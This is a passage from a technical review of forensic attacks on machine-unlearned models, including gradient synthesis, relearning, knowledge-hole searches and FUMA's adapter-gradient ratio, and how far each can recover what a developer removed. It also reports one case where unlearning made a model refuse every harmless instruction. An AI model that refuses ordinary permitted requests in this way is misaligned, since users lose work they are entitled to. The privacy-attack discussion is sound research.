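Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the artificial images for class $c$. The attacker chooses the class with the largest $\beta_c$. Hu and colleagues tried this on STL-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, and removed images from each class in turn. When they removed a whole class, the attack identified it in all ten cases after approximate unlearning and in nine after retraining. These scores are much more convincing than a similar percentage from Zheng and colleagues, because a random guess would be right only one time in ten.

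When Hu and colleagues removed only a tenth of a class, about five images, the attack still identified nine of the ten classes after approximate unlearning but only three after retraining. Partial removals are probably much harder to identify without the original model. A classifier that keeps 45 of 50 images of a class should still be confident about an artificial image of that class, and the investigator would have no earlier confidence value to compare with. Zheng and colleagues removed only whole classes.

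Without the original model, the investigator also loses access to the deleted content. Hu and colleagues had the weights of both versions and treated the difference between them as an estimate of the gradient that the deleted image had produced. They then adjusted an artificial image until its gradient pointed in the same direction. After approximate unlearning of a single image, this often recovered a recognisable picture. After retraining, it worked only when the training set was tiny, such as eight images. Some investigators routinely keep both versions, such as the central server considered in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025), which coordinates training across many users' devices and records every update.

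### Relearning a suspected class

Other attacks on a single classifier test a class already suspected of having been removed. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2025) fine-tunes the unlearned classifier on a few images of the suspected class and, as in the relearning tests on language models, counts the training steps until it recognises 75% of them. Each trial compared a removed class with five classes the classifier had never learned.

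Each image set had eleven runs, one for each of ten existing approximate methods and one for the paper's own defence. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on removed and never-learned classes) ranged from 60% to 96% against the existing methods. It was 51% to 52% against the paper's own defence and exactly 50%, which is chance, against retraining.

Gradient synthesis finds the missing class even after retraining, but it cannot show whether the classifier ever learned that class. Relearning speed can help answer that question, but only if the developer did not retrain. An investigator could therefore use gradient synthesis to identify the class, collect a few pictures of it, and use relearning to check for approximate unlearning.

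Individual removed images were harder to identify than removed classes, with accuracy reaching at most 58% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR20, which has 20 broad classes. Xiao and colleagues also applied the method to an image generator that had unlearned a person's face, using public photographs of that person. This requires the attacker to already suspect the right person.

Some studies start with a known removed class and test how much of it remains. According to *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), images of a removed class still cluster together in the features of unlearned classifiers, and a handful of real images is enough to restore recognition. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) work without real images. They generate random feature vectors, relabel the ones the classifier is least confident about as the removed class, and retrain the final layer.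 This restored recognition after several unlearning methods, but only some of those classifiers recovered more than one retrained without the class. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier was once trained on the class, because general-purpose features can support recognition of a class that was never in the training data.

### What carries over to language models

An investigator can also search for abnormal responses in a language model by comparing the loss or gradient on many questions and looking for outliers. But a language model has no closed list of labels like a classifier's. Its final layer has a row of weights for each token, and people's names are built from tokens that many other names share, so no output belongs to one person. The investigator therefore cannot synthesise an input for each possible answer or find an output that training left unused. Someone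 has to draw up a list of candidates, which may not include the removed person.

Image classes also make unusually good controls for one another. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images for each class, so a classifier should be fairly confident about all ten, and low confidence on one stands out. But some people and topics appear in text far more often than others, so a threshold based on the average across all candidates would mostly flag obscure names.

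The size of the removal also matters. Unlearning everything about a person resembles removing a class, but unlearning one fact about a well-known person is closer to deleting five images out of fifty. In that case, Hu and colleagues usually named the wrong class after retraining, even when they could compare the result with the original model.

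## How far the damage spreads from the removed topic

A language model has no list of classes to work through, so the investigator first needs some idea of where to look. Collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that the developer did not mean to remove, could help. Suppose a model that has lost virology also does badly on vaccines, somewhat better on cell biology and normally on French history. An investigator could question it on many subjects and narrow the search to the area where it does worst. This works only if the damage is greatest close to the removed topic.

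None of the studies below tried to infer the forget set from the unlearned model alone. The researchers already knew the forget set, and they measured nearly all the damage by comparing the unlearned model with the original. Their measurements still show what traces an investigator might look for.

### How to find a knowledge hole

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, set four conditions for a knowledge hole:

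1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The fourth condition separates collateral damage from intended damage. An investigator can check the first and third conditions, but would need the original model to check the second and the forget set to check the fourth.

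Ko and colleagues first looked for damage near the forget set. They had a language model pick four or five keywords from each forget example and write harmless questions around them. If an example explained how to make a bomb by mixing two chemicals, the questions might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen or the ordinary uses of one of the chemicals. A question therefore counts as "near" if it shares a word with the forget set, even if its subject is different.

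For the wider search, they used reinforcement learning to train another model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model fails. GPT-4o mini judged each question $q$ and the unlearned model's answer $r$, and gave the reward

$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

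where $c(q,r)$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. Bonuses for variety in wording and meaning discouraged the question writer from repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues kept every question that earned a 10 during this training.

The reward depends only on the unlearned model's answers, so an investigator could run the same search without the original model. The obstacle is that the search started from keyword questions drawn from the forget set and other questions drawn from the retain set.

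GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any whose answer a forget example might support. Ko and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from the wider search. The filter removed the most where the forget set consisted of biology papers, which contain a lot of harmless text. There, it cut the near questions from 1,000 to 105 and the distant ones from 1,627 to 359. Removing near-duplicates left 75 of the distant questions.

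Ko and colleagues paired that biology set with RMU, using the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They applied three other methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, to remove 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU, Yao and colleagues' version of gradient ascent, also trains the model to give mismatched answers. GAKL adds a penalty for departing from the original model's output on the retain set, and NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Ko and colleagues ran these three methods until a classifier found no harmful replies.

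The table gives average answer quality on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after unlearning. An answer that scores 1 is typically incomplete or gibberish. MT-Bench is a standard set of open-ended questions on general subjects.

| Method | Near questions | Near answers scoring 1 | Distant questions | Distant answers scoring 1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 6.7 → 5.1 |
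| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% | 6.7 → 6.0 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% | 7.3 → 7.0 |

Ko and colleagues' main result is that up to 98.7% of their test cases drew irrelevant or nonsensical answers. The 98.7% comes from RMU, which failed on 74 of the 75 distant questions. Those questions were chosen because the same model had already answered them with gibberish, so the figure measures how reliably it fails on them again, not how many harmless questions an RMU model gets wrong. A search for failures would find some in any model, and running the same search on the original model would show how many it finds without unlearning.

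The near questions are better evidence of how common the damage is, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without consulting the unlearned models. Between 32% and 75% of the unlearned models' answers scored 1, while none of the original models' answers did.

### Near holes and distant holes

The distant percentages are higher only because the search selected for failure, so they aren't evidence that damage grows with distance. MT-Bench is a fairer sample of distant questions. RMU lowered the model's score by 3.4 points on questions near the forget set and by 0.3 on MT-Bench. The other methods lowered it by 3.6 to 5.0 points on the near questions and by 0.7 to 1.6 on MT-Bench. The average damage was therefore two to eleven times as great on the near questions, although the two sets also differ in difficulty and different judges scored them.

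For RMU, even the wider search led back to the removed topic. Some of its starting questions were about randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, and the keyword questions covered cancer, food safety and toxicology. Yet nearly all the gaps it found in the model's knowledge were about viruses: how they cause disease, how laboratories detect them and how vaccines against them work. This is the best sign so far that an investigator could infer the removed topic from the damage.

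The other three methods would have misled someone trying to infer the removed topic. Their failures far from that topic included questions on cooking, entertainment and folklore, which don't suggest drugs or weapons. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here", and the NPOGD model broke down when asked how to catch a butterfly.

The damage from RMU looks less scattered than the damage from gradient ascent, but the difference in method may not be the cause. The three scattered cases had a forget set of 50 assorted harmful answers, which share no single topic. Their search also started partly from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that includes questions on myths and superstitions, so some of the folklore may have come from there. Running all four methods on the same forget set would separate these explanations, but Ko and colleagues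 did not do this.

The way a model fails can identify the unlearning method even when the topics it fails on are uninformative. The LLMU model often wrote readable sentences about something else, as expected from its training on mismatched answers. When asked about the best way to lose weight, it replied that the smell of freedom was as sweet as sugar cane in Cuba. The GAKL model's broken answers were rarely readable.

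Damage near the removed topic also appeared late. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model gave harmful answers only 4% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers to prompts near the topic scored 1. By step 740, the harmful answers had stopped, and 38.5% of the answers to nearby prompts scored 1. The wider search found failures at both steps and at step 400, when more than half of the model's answers to the harmful prompts were still harmful. A developer who stopped at step 600 and accepted the few remaining harmful answers would therefore have left failures far from the topic, with almost no concentration of damage around it.

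The amount of damage also depends on chance. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times with different random seeds, this time training all the weights instead of a small add-on. The average score on the near questions was 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so some copies had much more damage for an investigator to find than others.

### Which questions suffer together

Inferring the removed topic from the damage also requires the investigator to judge correctly which topics are close together in the model. People would probably group topics by subject, but unlearning can spread through other kinds of similarity.

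One of these is the form of an answer. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text. They removed 6,128 unsafe pairs of images and questions, then created harmless tasks on other subjects that reused patterns from the forgotten answers. A pattern could be an overall plan, such as a step-by-step solution, or a phrase such as "fill A with B".

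After RMU, the average quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to these tasks fell from 7.2 to 1.5 out of 10. After a preference method, it fell to 4.0, and refusals rose from about 1% to 33%. You et al. say that every method they compared removed the unsafe material and kept the model useful on standard tests, but their figures support this only for RMU and the preference method. NPO reduced the model's scores to zero on all three standard tests, and after a method based on KL divergence, the model still answered 60% of unsafe requests, down from 65%.

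An investigator who saw these failures would conclude that the model has trouble giving instructions, which could result from removing advice on weapons, drugs or fraud. The test format may also exaggerate the contrast with general ability, because some standard tests ask for a yes, a no or a few words, while these tasks ask for longer answers. Krishnan and colleagues found something similar in text models. When they removed facts from OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, its answers to unrelated questions got worse, but its results on two multiple-choice tests did not. An investigator who relies on multiple-choice tests could therefore miss the damage.

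You et al. also tried to prevent the damage by shielding common answer patterns during unlearning. On LLaVA, this removed the unsafe answers and kept the quality on their tasks at 7.1, so a careful developer might leave no such evidence. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model, the share of unsafe requests that succeeded instead rose from 17% to 80%.

Personal records are a sharper test of the idea of nearness, because two people's details may share only their format. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, trained a small Llama model on personal details from the emails of the energy company Enron, then unlearned a fifth of the records. Before unlearning, the model gave the right detail for about 15% of all records. After gradient ascent, it did so for 0.5% of the targeted records and 0.4% of the untargeted ones. Both figures also fell below 1% when only one record in twenty was targeted.

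To find out which untargeted records suffered most, Chen and colleagues computed a forgetting score for each:

$$\mathrm{FS}(x,y) = \log P_{\text{original}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{unlearned}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ the private detail, so a higher score means a larger drop in probability. They then checked three measures of how close a record was to the targeted ones:

| Measure of closeness | Correlation with the forgetting score |
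|---|---|
| Position in the network of who emailed whom | −0.05 |
| Similarity of activations | At most 0.36 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.73 after gradient ascent, 0.55 after NPO |

Two records have similar gradients when training on either would move the weights in the same direction. Every question in the experiment used the same template, asking for a given type of detail about a named person, which probably explains much of the similarity. Connections in the social network did not predict the damage. One of the people best connected to the targets had a score of −3.74, meaning that unlearning made the model more likely to reveal that person's detail.

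The effect does not depend on ties between people. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors, who have no links to one another. Gradient ascent again brought direct answers to zero for both targeted and untargeted authors. An investigator could tell from such a model that its developer had removed a certain type of personal detail, but checking the contacts of a person the model had forgotten would not help identify the target.

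Connections between facts do matter for some other kinds of knowledge. In experiments on PISTOL, the set of invented contracts, highly interconnected data was harder to remove cleanly. On DUSK, methods often failed to remove facts found only in the forget set without harming facts that also appear in the retain set. Damage to shared facts could lead an investigator to a group of related documents, but it would not show which of them the developer had targeted, because the others contain the same facts.

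### Damage that says nothing about the topic

The developer's other choices change where the damage falls, even when the forget set stays the same. Ko and colleagues added the holes they had found to the retain set and repeated the unlearning with LLMU. The share of near answers scoring 1 fell from 38.5% to 8.1%. They repeated the search, the retain-set update and the unlearning twice more, and the share rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%. Each search found new distant holes. All four models had the same target, but an investigator who mapped their damage might have guessed a different one for each.

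The removed topic may not even be the one on which the unlearned model scores lowest. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent knowledge is harder to unlearn, for real facts in OLMo-7B as well as for the invented biographies. The real facts covered capital cities, who wrote which books, and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, then removed either 100 common facts or 100 rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the rare facts more thoroughly. In some cases it stopped giving the common facts in its answers but still recognised them almost perfectly when asked whether they were true.

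Suppose a developer makes a model forget a famous scientist, and the damage spreads to what it knows about a few obscure colleagues. If common facts are harder than obscure ones to remove by accident, as they are to remove deliberately, the model could end up knowing less about the colleagues than about the scientist. This is a guess, because Krishnan and colleagues measured the facts they targeted and the model's general ability, not the neighbours of each fact.

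Methods that change activations can add side effects of their own. RMU shifts them in a random direction, but Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tried directions that stand for a concept. They trained a simple classifier to separate the activations on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and took its weights as the direction $v$. They then trained the model to move its activations on hazardous text from $h$ to

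$$h + c\,v$$

where $c$ sets the size of the shift, while its activations on Wikipedia text stayed the same. The forget set consisted of hazardous biology and cybersecurity in every case.

After unlearning with a random direction, Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of harmless instructions, close to the 3.8% it refused before. After unlearning with the refusal direction, it refused all of them. Both versions lost similar amounts of hazardous knowledge and did nearly as well as the original model on a general exam. Refusals this widespread would make it harder to identify the removed topic from what the model refuses.

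Other directions could mislead an investigator about which subject was removed. In one test, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B the name of a country and left it to guess that they wanted the capital. The original model was right 24.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 0.7% after unlearning with a direction for naming a person's language, and rose to 69.0% after unlearning with a direction for naming capitals. Both versions had unlearned the same hazardous text, but the first looks as if someone had removed geography. An investigator might well have caught the mistake by asking for the capital outright, since the original model's accuracy rose to 91.5% when the prompt specified the task.

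A random direction is less likely to have such effects because, as Dang and colleagues prove, it is almost at right angles to any given concept in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, one copy of Mistral-7B that had unlearned with a random direction failed to label 93% of positive film reviews as either positive or negative. The original model had given every review one of the two labels.

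An investigator can discount some of this damage by varying the subject and the form of a question separately. If the model refuses harmless requests on every subject, the refusals are evidence about the unlearning method. Differences between subjects can point to the removed topic only if they persist when the form of the question changes.

### Testing the inference without the forget set

Judging by these results, collateral damage could at best reveal the field or type of record that was removed. In Ko and colleagues' RMU model, the damage points to a field about as broad as virology, and in the Enron model, to personal details. In neither case could an investigator use it to identify a specific person or question. The damage after LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD is scattered and does not point to any subject area.

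An investigator might not need many questions to find the damaged field. A model that merely lacks a fact usually gives a fluent wrong answer, whereas nearly half of the RMU model's answers to near questions were broken. Suppose the investigator asks 20 harmless questions in each of 100 fields, and the model gives broken answers 1% of the time in undamaged fields. In a field as badly damaged as the near questions, about nine of the 20 answers would be broken. An undamaged field would have three or more broken answers only about once in a thousand tries, so most likely none of the other 99 would have that many.

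The estimate depends on the damage stopping at the edge of the field, and the failures on mushrooms and butterflies show that it may not. It also depends on the unlearning method leaving broken answers. If the unlearned model gives fluent wrong answers instead, the investigator has to distinguish them from errors caused by ordinary ignorance, and the base-rate problem returns.

A direct test would need many removals with known targets. Researchers could make 50 copies of one model and remove a different field from each, choosing fields that are about equally common in the training data. They would repeat this with several unlearning methods and several retain sets, since both affect which other topics are damaged. They would also train some control copies for just as long on harmless text, without removing anything.

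Someone who did not know which copy was which would then receive the copies one at a time, without the original or the forget set. They would ask each copy the same questions, with an equal number from each of the 50 fields, and rank the fields by how badly the copy did in each. Random ranking would give a recall@5 of 10%. The control copies would show how often a field stands out when nobody has removed one. Ko and colleagues' wider search could be a second method if its starting questions came from the common list instead of the forget set.

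The researchers, who know the targets, could use the same answers to plot the failure rate against distance from the removed field. Because nobody would have selected these questions for failure, the plot would show whether failures are most common at the target. Repeating this with narrower targets, such as one family of viruses or one scientist, would show how narrow a target can be before the worst damage no longer reveals it.

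## Ranking candidate questions by loss and gradient

Collateral damage might point an investigator to a field such as virology, but not to a single removed question. Mou, Deepak and two colleagues looked for that question in *FUMA* (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks) by giving the investigator a pool of candidates that was certain to contain it. An ordinary membership attack tests whether a record was in a model's training data, while FUMA tests whether a question was in the forget set. The researchers published the work at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025 under the title *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*.

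### One question and one adapter

Mou and colleagues made copies of Llama-2 7B and trained each to unlearn one question and its answer. The question was about one of TOFU's invented authors in 71 copies and about a real celebrity from RWKU in another 30. Each copy was meant to lose that answer but keep its other answers about the same person. The abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but the experiments used only gradient difference, which Mou and colleagues chose because it did best when they compared the four.

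They trained each copy on its question for 600 epochs (passes through the forget set) and changed only an adapter. In this technique, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

An attention matrix in Llama-2 7B is 4,096 by 4,096. The adapters had rank 8, so $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. Together they hold about 0.4% as many numbers as $W$.

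The investigator gets the unlearned copy, with the adapter still separate, and five questions, one of which is the removed question. In easy mode, the four wrong candidates come from the whole dataset. In hard mode, they are about the same person as the removed question. The investigator doesn't know the removed answer, so they have to compute every score from the question alone.

### Five ways to score a candidate

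The simplest score is the model's loss on the question, averaged over its $n$ tokens:

$$\ell(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(q_i \mid q_1,\dots,q_{i-1})$$

The investigator picks the candidate with the highest loss, on the assumption that unlearning makes the model less comfortable with the question.

A more elaborate version has the model write several answers to each candidate. The investigator computes the loss of the question together with each answer and keeps the lowest value. If even the best answer has a high loss, the model may have lost the answer it once had. (An appendix instead describes this score as an average over opening segments of the question, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

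For the third method, Mou and colleagues gave the model's answers to GPT-4 and asked it which question the model had unlearned. They did this only for the invented authors, because GPT-4 could have spotted wrong answers about celebrities from its own knowledge.

The last two scores need white-box access. One is the size of the gradient of $\ell(q)$, averaged over all layers. The other compares the gradient in the adapter with the gradient everywhere else:

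$$R(q) = \frac{\text{average gradient size in the adapter layers}}{\text{average gradient size in the other layers}}$$

The table gives recall@1 with five candidates.

| Score | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Loss on the question | 0.198 | 0.148 |
| Loss over sampled answers | 0.227 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4 reading the answers | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Gradient size | 0.405 | 0.346 |
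| Adapter ratio | 0.990 | 0.990 |

With 101 models, guessing would score between about 0.12 and 0.28 in 95% of experiments. The two loss scores and GPT-4's choices are therefore no better than guesses. The adapter ratio missed the removed question in one of the 101 models.

GPT-4 may have had little to find because the models' answers had only partly changed. Mou and colleagues chose 600 epochs because the answers began to change at about that point. In their own samples, however, one model still gave the correct birthplace of the invented author Evelyn Desmet, Brussels, at epoch 600 and switched to Montreal only at epoch 700. Another still named an author's genre correctly at epoch 900. The models also answered fluently, so they gave none of the refusals that Au and colleagues search for.

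In hard mode, GPT-4 placed the removed question among its top two choices 52% of the time and among its top three 72% of the time, compared with 40% and 60% by chance. Both results are about two standard errors above chance, so they could reflect a weak signal or luck.

### Why a high loss does not identify the question

Questions differ in difficulty even before unlearning. Suppose the removed question had a loss of 1.0 in the original model and unlearning raised it to 1.6. Another question in the pool, containing an unusual name, might have had a loss of 2.0 all along, so an investigator ranking by loss would pick that one instead. Mou and colleagues give this explanation.

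The training objective may also matter. TOFU's version of gradient difference raises the loss on the answer, so an investigator who measures only the question's loss is measuring text that the unlearning did not directly target. Kaleem, by contrast, knew the true birth cities and could look up their probabilities.

Mou and colleagues also tried two other measures of uncertainty, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the probability of the most likely token, because they expected the model to be less certain after the removed question. They also tried reweighting the loss towards keywords and telling the model to admit when it didn't know. They say none of these beat the scores in the table, but they give no figures.

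With the original model, the investigator should be able to correct for difficulty by subtracting each question's original loss from its loss after unlearning. In the example above, the removed question would stand out with a rise of 0.6. When Mou and colleagues tried this, recall@1 in easy mode rose from 0.198 to 0.493, somewhat better than with gradient size. They describe the loss difference as needing much weaker assumptions than the gradient. It doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require the original model.

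In hard mode, the loss difference scored 0.253, which is within the range of guessing. The most likely reason is that removing one question about a person also raised the loss on other questions about that person. If so, the original model would help an investigator find the person, but not tell which facts about that person the developer removed.

### Where the gradient signal comes from

Mou and colleagues propose that unlearning leaves a sharp local bump in the loss. A question on the bump may still have a lower loss than other questions, but its gradient is large, meaning that its loss changes quickly as the weights change.

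To test the idea, they measured curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. They estimated the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for the removed question and four similar ones. They then expressed the removed question's curvature in standard deviations from the other four. The difference was −0.008, effectively zero, before unlearning and 0.240 afterwards.

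The change is in the predicted direction but small. If curvature values follow a bell curve, a question 0.24 standard deviations above the rest would have the highest curvature of five only about 26% of the time. Curvature alone therefore cannot explain a recall of 0.405, let alone 0.990.

Splitting the gradient by layer is more informative:

| Gradient used | Recall@1, easy mode |
|---|---|
| Layers outside the adapter | 0.327 |
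| All layers | 0.405 |
| Adapter layers only | 0.792 |
| Adapter layers divided by the others | 0.990 |

Most of the signal is in the adapter. The mathematics of LoRA suggests why. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix $W'$, the gradients with respect to the two thin matrices are

$$\nabla_B\,\ell = G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A\,\ell = B^{\top} G$$

Each adapter gradient is the ordinary gradient $G$ multiplied by a matrix that 600 epochs of training had fitted to one question. When the investigator tries that question again, $G$ is likely to line up with the directions in $A$ and $B$, and the adapter gradient is large. For an unrelated question, most of $G$ points in other directions, and the multiplication removes it. Dividing by the gradient in the other layers then cancels out ordinary causes of a large gradient, such as the question's difficulty. Unlike the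 raw loss, the ratio therefore corrects for difficulty without the original model. Mou and colleagues did not test this explanation, though it fits their figures better than curvature does.

Unlearning also probably does not always make the loss sharper. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) measured flatness as the share of small perturbations that leave the loss nearly unchanged, and found that networks trained in the ordinary way can become flatter after unlearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that NPO and smoothed versions of it produce very different loss surfaces around the forget set but similar ones around the retain set. A developer's choice of method could therefore strengthen or weaken this trace without any visible difference elsewhere.

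### Larger pools and the search by topic

The adapter ratio works almost as well in much larger pools:

| Candidates | Recall@1, adapter ratio | Recall@1, loss over sampled answers | Recall@1, random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.001 |

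These are easy-mode pools, because a single person has too few questions to fill a larger one. The removed question's lead shrinks as the pool grows, with its ratio averaging 31% above that of the best wrong candidate among five candidates and 12% above among 1,000. A pool of 100,000 might therefore be harder, but 98% recall among 1,000 candidates is still far stronger than anything an investigator could get from collateral damage.

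Mou and colleagues also describe a search with "no candidates given", which they ran on the 30 models that had unlearned a question about a celebrity. They first computed the adapter ratio for each topic in RWKU, such as Stephen King or Mark Hamill, and kept the three topics with the highest ratios. They then ranked every question in the benchmark about those three people. The removed question came first in 27 of the 30 models (a recall@1 of 0.900) and was among the top three in 28.

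The label is misleading because RWKU supplied both the 200 names and the 2,878 questions. An investigator with neither would have had to think of the right celebrity, then write the right question. Thinking of the right name is feasible for famous people, since anyone can compile a list of several thousand. It is much less feasible when the target is a private individual who asked a company to delete their data.

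The two-stage search reduces computation. RWKU has about 14 questions per person, so the investigator scores 200 names and about 43 questions instead of all 2,878 questions. It doesn't improve accuracy, since ranking 1,000 questions directly found the right one 98% of the time. The first stage is also useful by itself, because names alone were enough to put the right person in the top three in at least 28 of the 30 models. An investigator could therefore identify the person without guessing the question. A useful further test would use 10,000 names, most of them people the model barely knows.

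### What the ratio needs from the developer

To compute the ratio, the investigator must know which weights belong to the adapter. A developer can easily hide them by adding $BA$ to $W$ and publishing only the sum. The merged model gives the same outputs, but nobody can recover $BA$ from the sum without the original $W$.

Mou and colleagues did not try merged weights, but their recall of 0.327 with "non-LoRA" gradients should carry over to a merged model if those gradients include the frozen matrices. The gradient with respect to the frozen matrix $W$ is the same as the gradient with respect to the merged matrix $W'$, because a small change to either has the same effect on the model. This recall is well above chance for five candidates, but the method may not help much with a long list. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same performance corresponds to a recall of about 3% with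 100 candidates and 0.4% with 1,000.

An investigator who also had the original model could subtract $W$ from $W'$ to recover the adapter's directions, then compute something close to the ratio. This would probably work far better than the loss difference, but both methods require the original model.

The evidence that the attack works after full fine-tuning, in which the developer changes every weight, is weaker than Mou and colleagues suggest. They repeated the unlearning of nine questions with adapters of eight ranks, from 8 to 128, and the attack's success did not change, so they infer that it may generalise to full fine-tuning. But each model still had a separate adapter to compare with the rest of the network. Full fine-tuning leaves no untouched layers for the denominator, so the ratio is no longer defined. In their limitations, Mou and colleagues call full fine-tuning an important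 next step.

The training schedule was also very favourable to the investigator, because the model saw the same question 600 times in the exact wording that later appeared in the pool. A developer removing a person's data would be more likely to use many questions or whole documents, with fewer passes through each. In FUMA, the margin between the target and the next candidate grew when Mou and colleagues removed up to 20 questions about one author, so larger forget sets did not weaken the trace. They did not test reworded candidates, and an outside investigator would rarely guess the developer's exact wording.

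When FUMA varied the number of epochs with eight questions in hard mode, the ratio ranked the right question first every time, even after only 100 epochs. In the sample answers, models trained for 100 epochs still repeated the original answer word for word. The ratio therefore seems to detect heavy training of the adapter on a question, whether or not the model forgot anything. Training an adapter to teach or correct a fact might affect the ratio in the same way. A control in which some adapters learned a question instead of unlearning it would settle this, but FUMA does not include one.

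FUMA also includes only models that have had a question removed, and every pool contains that question. The investigator therefore knows that a right answer exists and always names the top candidate. To use the ratio on a model of unknown history, an auditor would need a threshold for how far the top candidate must stand out, and the experiments do not provide one. All the models are copies of Llama-2 7B. Mou and colleagues also tried the smaller Phi-1.5 but dropped it because it wrote nonsense after unlearning, despite scoring well on TOFU's measures.

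### Later tests that use one model

Several later attacks still compare the model before and after unlearning, including the gradient test in *WARP* (2025) and the attacks in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025). Others query only the unlearned model and tend to correct for a question's difficulty in some other way.

Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, compare each text with altered versions of itself. They make 15 versions, each with about 30% of the tokens replaced by similar ones, and measure the model's loss on each. From these losses they compute 14 features, such as the average and the spread, which a small classifier uses to label the text as forgotten, retained or unrelated. The investigator needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

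The loss was unusually flat around forgotten texts, changing little from one version to the next. This does not necessarily contradict the sharp bump in FUMA, because Cohen and colleagues change the text and hold the weights fixed, whereas Mou and colleagues measure what happens when the weights change. The two studies also use different unlearning methods.

The classifier separated forgotten texts from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.81 across all the models, compared with 0.49 for the plain loss. The average fell to 0.72 when the investigator had only a paraphrase of each text, a condition FUMA does not test. Results varied widely between models. The AUROC was about 0.94 on models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material with RMU, but between 0.54 and 0.58 on a model that had unlearned ten of TOFU's authors, and between 0.75 and 0.79 on one that had unlearned 20.

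The high WMDP scores may not be entirely due to unlearning. WMDP has no set of comparable unseen texts, so Cohen and colleagues used its test questions as the unrelated group, and a classifier could learn to distinguish them from the other texts by style. The signal was weakest in TOFU, where all the texts look alike. Running the same classifier on the original models would show how much of the score comes from the texts themselves. The method also needs labelled examples, up to 1,000 per benchmark in these experiments, and an investigator has no examples known to be forgotten. The investigator would have to unlearn something from another model and hope that the same pattern applies.

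A text's least likely tokens are not an easy substitute. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* applied a membership test based on them to small models that had unlearned two TOFU authors, and the test's AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.64 even for the three best unlearning methods.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) corrects for difficulty by using many "shadow" models. The attacker knows how the developer trained and unlearned the real model, and builds the shadow models in the same way. Some learn the suspected text and then unlearn it, while others never see that text but unlearn something else. The attacker records each shadow model's loss or confidence on the text, which gives one distribution for "removed" and another for "never learned". The attacker then queries the real model once and computes a likelihood ratio,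 dividing the probability density of the observed value under the "removed" distribution by its density under the "never learned" distribution. FUMA does not estimate this ratio.

The attack found up to 54% of the removed short sequences from Wikipedia text while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Naderloui and colleagues focused on examples that models memorise unusually well, which made the attack easier.

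*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reported an earlier test of this kind, using ten shadow models that had unlearned a set of examples and ten that had never been trained on them. Comparing each example's loss with the distributions of its loss in the two groups of models worked much better than fitting one rule to the losses of all the examples. This is further evidence that loss carries information about removal, provided the investigator knows what loss to expect for that text.

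Training shadow models is feasible for a small network but not for a large commercial one, and the investigator would have to know or guess the developer's unlearning method. Even then, most flagged texts would be false alarms if removed texts were rare among the candidates. If one of 1,000 candidates was removed, and the test has a hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flagged text has about a 5% chance of being the removed one.

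## Searching for the removed person through refusals

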